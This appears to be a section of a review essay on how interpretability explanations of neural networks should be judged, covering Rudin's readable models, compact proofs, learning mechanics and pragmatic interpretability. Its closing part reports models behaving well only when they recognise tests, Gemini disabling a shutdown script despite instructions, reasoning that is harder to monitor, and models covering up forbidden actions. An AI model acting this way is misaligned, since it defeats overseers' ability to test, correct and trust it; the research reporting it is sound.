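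The standards also conflict when a claim is revised. If v fails on medical questions, a researcher might propose that honesty occupies a group of three directions. Hu and colleagues would treat this as progress, because under the first principle the single direction was a hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would suspect an ad hoc repair, like the extra circles in Ptolemy's astronomy. They count a repair as ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward result but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any reason to expect it. The three directions could pass this test with independent evidence, and they would be more convincing if they also predicted something new, such as which legal questions will cause errors.

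None of these conflicts makes the standards incompatible in principle, and the standards often apply to different stages of the work. A researcher can define the quantity, state what would refute the claim, run the experiments that Hu and colleagues suggest, and then use the virtues to choose between the accounts that remain. The practical obstacle is the amount of work this takes. Compact proofs come closest to meeting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standards, but it isn't yet clear how to get useful guarantees from them for much larger models.

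Williams and colleagues doubt that one standard should suit everybody. They defend explanatory pluralism, the view that science needs several overlapping models for different purposes. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is correct, and interpretability researchers may similarly need one way of dividing up a network to control its outputs and another to detect deception. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by whether it matches a single true structure. Others go further and would accept usefulness on practical tasks as the main test.

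Joshi and colleagues make the idea more exact by having the task determine which explanations a researcher must tell apart. Sorting honest answers from lies requires only a boundary between the two groups, and v may be a mixture of several variables. Steering requires separating honesty from other concepts, though not necessarily finding each variable within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual variables.

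The difference matters for the direction v. A company that uses v to detect lies could tolerate it also responding to the model's reluctance to share private information, as long as it still detects the lies. Steering with the same direction might cause harm. Williams and colleagues imagine a circuit that withholds the home addresses of public figures. Most people would want to keep that circuit, but turning up "honesty" might switch it off. A direction that responds to formality would be a problem for both uses, because it would miss lies in formal language, and steering with it might only make the model's lies more formal.

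## Should trained networks be studied by the methods of empirical science at all?

All the standards for accepting an explanation apply to research that forms hypotheses about a trained network and tests them. Some researchers would rather do something else. One group wants models that need no explaining, and another wants proofs instead of tests. A third would rather explain how training produces networks, and a fourth asks only whether a method helps with a practical task.

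### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She says that such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because if one matched the original everywhere, we wouldn't need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, the people who rely on it don't know in which cases it is wrong.

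Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a more complicated way than the journalists' model did. Race could therefore help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it, which is the same problem as in the example of the sofa and the cat. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

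Rudin also offers a readable alternative, three rules found by an algorithm called CORELS. They use only age and the number of past crimes, yet predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). A judge can also easily see what the three rules leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is.

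Rudin argues that simple models usually perform about as well as complicated ones when each input already means something, as an age does, although people often assume that readable models are less accurate. In her team's project to predict failures of New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

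This is convincing for data of that kind. Images and text are harder, because a single pixel, for example, means almost nothing by itself. Rudin thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. But nobody has a readable model that writes text as well as the leading language models. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about heavy tails, a short readable model that does so may not exist. Her claim that explanations must be wrong also applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. The statement "this head copies names" can be true of one head in GPT-2 small without describing the other 143.

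*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that a simplified explanation of a complex model will contain some falsehood, but points out that scientists routinely learn from simplified models. Oh's standard, "bounded factivity", requires an explanation to be true within limits that the researcher states and to make testable predictions. By this reasoning, the same applies to a readable model, which simplifies the world just as an explanation simplifies a model.

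Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in stained sections of human pancreas. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. But the best network relied on nerve tissue and two other kinds of cell, and the explanations also highlighted nearby fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that, after allowing for age, sex and body mass, the clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

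Rudin and Oh are partly discussing different situations. A defendant needs the real reason for one decision and may lose their freedom because of a misleading explanation, whereas in a laboratory a misleading explanation usually wastes an experiment. Oh's defence also leaves out models that generate text or pictures, relies on a single case, and offers no way to measure whether an explanation's stated limits are good enough.

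### From the model to the world

The measurements in the diabetes study tested a claim about the pancreas, not the network, so the explanations could have misrepresented the network badly and still have pointed to something real. Oh and Jin (2026) show in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation can also be entirely right about a network that predicts perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

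They distinguish checks of reliability, which compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, from checks of faithfulness, which compare the explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so making either check stricter wouldn't show whether the two match.

Suppose somebody trains a network on the answers of a calculator that adds modulo 113 by dividing and keeping the remainder. The network might get every sum right, and researchers might establish beyond doubt that it adds by rotating around circles. The calculator doesn't add this way, so they would have to open it or interfere with it to find out how it works.

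Oh and Jin say that scientists likewise need support from outside the model before they claim to know how a phenomenon works. This support can be independent theory, evidence from similar systems that people already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. They require less for a hypothesis, but it must at least connect with such theory or evidence, or be testable. Otherwise it may only describe an accident of the training data.

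This argument weakens one popular reason for experimenting on trained networks, the hope that a network that predicts well must have discovered how things work. It doesn't count against experiments that aim to explain the network itself.

### Proof instead of sampling

A rule that holds on a sample may fail on the next input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to remove this risk by turning an understanding of how a network works into a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

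They first studied one network by ordinary experimental methods. Its head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the input contains 40, 41 and two much smaller numbers, the head gives 41 about 77% of its attention.

A proof then consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number can't be higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

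The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A shorter one relies on the fact that the head mixes the numbers it attends to, so that, roughly, two distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worse of them would alone. Checking simpler inputs such as 10, 10, 63, 5 and 40, 40, 63, 5 is therefore enough to show that the network is right about 10, 40, 63, 5. This let Gross and colleagues check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For still shorter proofs, they grouped all numbers well below the largest and always assumed the most harmful case.

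| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without matching the worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The difference between the last two rows comes from some algebra. Suppose two terms both depend on y, and we need the lowest possible value of their sum. If we take the lowest value of each term separately, we may be assuming that y is 3 in one and 50 in the other, which can't happen. Gross and colleagues moved the part of the second term that depends mainly on y into the first, so that most of the calculation used the same y.

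Across 102 ways of building a proof, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of the network's numbers unexplained. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted the simplified account more closely tended to get better guarantees. A guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs for this purpose because they work for any causal account of a mechanism, however it was found. But researchers still have to find the account first, and here they found it by experiment. The proofs also revealed nothing new about accuracy on this task, since the network could be run on every input.

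The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is noise, the small deviations of every part of a network from any simple account of it. These deviations may largely cancel in practice, but unless we can show why, we have to assume in a proof that they combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention scores, the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

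More layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a limit on the error after each layer, which in simplified form is

εₗ ≤ K εₗ₋₁ + δ.

Here εₗ is the limit after layer l, K is the most a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ is the new error the layer adds. If K is 2 and δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer and about 41 after twelve.

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to modular addition and to the networks that combine reorderings, but they had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers from one list of features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the recipe gave informative limits for single layers of ordinary units, but not for the whole model.

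Other researchers try to prove less, considering only inputs close to a given one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of language model. (A transcoder imitates what a layer does instead of reconstructing its activations.) They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of GPT-2, about eight or nine of the autoencoder's top 20 features stayed the same. When another model paraphrased the whole sentence, about two did. An auditor who relied on the features might mistake a request about growing a pathogen for one about workplace culture.

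Ladner and Althoff then calculated guaranteed limits on how far an autoencoder's output could differ from the real activations when words were swapped for synonyms. They retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to take these limits into account, which reduced its limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive the swaps. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the one-word changes, so some of this instability probably comes from the model rather than the autoencoder. The guarantees also apply to only one layer at a time, because current verification programs can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports that complete verification methods scale poorly to attention layers.

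Better methods might overcome the noise, but a proof also needs an exact statement, such as "the network outputs the largest of four numbers". Nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats in general, however well they understand its mechanism.

### Explaining the training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* sets out a programme for studying how networks learn instead of the trained networks that result, as Lillicrap and Kording recommended. It calls this programme "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. Researchers know the exact rule for each step of training and can record every weight and activation along the way, but training is still hard to explain because millions of weights influence one another. The paper therefore proposes looking for laws about averages and totals, as physicists do for gases. Training might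 have quantities equivalent to temperature and pressure even if trained networks do not.

Some of its best results concern the settings that engineers choose. If engineers double both the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) and the number of examples per step, and take half as many steps, the weights often follow nearly the same path. The best learning rate also tends to change as networks get wider, so engineers used to have to search for it again on large, expensive models. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays almost constant, and engineers can now tune a small network and reuse the settings on a large one.

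Very different networks also seem to end up alike. Image generators with different architectures, for example, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Behaviour that many networks share should depend only on what they have in common, which makes a simple explanation more likely. However, how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Theorists also still can't predict, in realistic cases, how fast a model's loss will fall as the model gets more data and parameters, although measurements show that the loss follows a regular curve.

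*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes two ways to support research on mechanisms:

- **Checking its assumptions.** Researchers often assume that features are directions in the activations, that circuits occupy only a few components, and that few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and derive them from the data and the learning rule.
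- **Explaining where mechanisms come from.** Biologists understand organs better because they know about evolution. In the same way, an account of training might explain why induction heads form at all, which a description of a finished head doesn't.

Help also goes the other way. Induction heads and the waves in networks that add have already given theorists definite things to explain.

The programme competes less with experiments on trained networks than it first seems to. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. A theory might predict that waves will form in networks that add, but researchers would still have to examine a particular network to find which unit carries which wave. The programme is also thoroughly empirical, since it demands measurable predictions that can fail,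 so it changes the subject of research more than the method.

The work is also slow. The paper lists ten open problems that such a theory is expected to solve within the next decade, and some teams at AI companies don't think they can wait that long.

### Judging by usefulness

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had earlier led the work on addition by rotation, which is about as thorough as reverse-engineering has been. The team now chooses problems by their relevance to the safety of very capable AI and measures progress with proxy tasks.

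A proxy task has a clear result and stands in for a goal that nobody can measure yet. If the goal is to catch future models that secretly pursue aims of their own, a proxy task might be to discover an aim that other researchers have deliberately trained into a current model. The DeepMind team also advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

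Its leading example, which also opens the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that went with recognising a test and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This simple method, called steering, worked, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

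The result was useful, but its meaning is less certain, because the direction might also have carried something related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely but says that researchers should check for it. That requires knowing what else the direction affects, which is a question about mechanism, so usefulness can't completely replace explanation even in the team's favourite case.

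The team had learned to value proxy tasks from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but later felt that this had revealed little about whether they were useful. Tests on specific tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were more helpful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

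In another case, the team investigated a model's behaviour without using its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a simulated computer terminal and was warned that the system would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of a drive to survive, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

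The DeepMind team no longer aims for a complete account, but it still uses the methods of empirical science, forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment. It even counts predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect as a proxy task, provided that the underlying question matters.

Some critics objected that great discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and a field that studies only problems with a foreseeable benefit may never find a deep explanation of how networks work. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce risk even if none solves the whole problem. The team admits that its approach might miss breakthroughs and wants some people to continue basic research, though it expects curiosity to attract more than enough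 of them. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

A method can also score well on a proxy without achieving the goal. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test but miss every lie that a model tells without writing such a statement.

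A year later, Anthropic's team moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research, including new work on describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes a recent split in the field between an ambitious camp, which still hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic one.

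One of Lindsey's reasons makes the DeepMind team's simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, look less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it may not be enough for newer models, and the simplest method that works may then be to examine activations.

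The other main reason is that models have misbehaved outside the laboratory, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team now helps investigate such incidents. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to act. Even if a team asks these questions for practical reasons, a false answer could lead it to fix the wrong thing.
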